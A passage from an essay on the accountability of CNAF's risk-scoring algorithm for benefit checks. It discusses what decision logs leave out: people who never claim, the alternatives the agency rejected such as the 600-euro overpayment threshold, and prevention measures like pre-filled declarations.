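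Even a perfect log of an agency's decisions omits people who never apply. The French social ministries' statistics office estimated from survey and tax data that about a third of the households entitled to RSA in 2018 did not claim it. CNAF searches its own files for recipients who may be missing out on in-work benefit, but that search can't find households with no file. Finding them requires data from outside the agency, such as tax records, and a legal basis for using it.

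### Why the agency chose this rule

A log records the rule a program applied but not the alternatives the agency rejected. CNAF has documented some of its smaller choices well. It tested whether to raise the score for households with a child over 18, 19 or 20. All three ages helped predict overpayments, and CNAF chose 19 because its link to them was strongest.

CNAF has much less evidence to support its most important choice, the definition of a large overpayment. The 600-euro threshold dates from the 2018 model. Benefits have since risen with inflation, so it now covers smaller overpayments in real terms and potentially more people. CNAF's statisticians looked at descriptive figures and found no better threshold. But when the working group gave 1,000 euros as an example, CNAF replied that measuring the effect would require building a complete new model, which it considered disproportionate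 work.

That may be a fair judgement about staff time, but it doesn't show whether a different threshold would have put fewer lone parents at the top of the list. To answer this, an agency would have to record each serious alternative, with the number of errors it would find and the groups it would affect. Cobbe and colleagues' proposal to keep discarded designs would cover part of this, but only for designs that somebody had tried.

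Some alternatives do not involve a score. Members of the ethics committee asked CNAF to compare targeted checks with a campaign to prevent overpayments, and the fund answered that it was still analysing the causes of overpayments. Pre-filled declarations are one form of prevention. A year after their introduction, people accepted 96% of them without asking for changes, according to CNAF (2026). The log of a check can record that a mother declared the wrong income, but not whether a simpler form would have prevented the mistake and the check.
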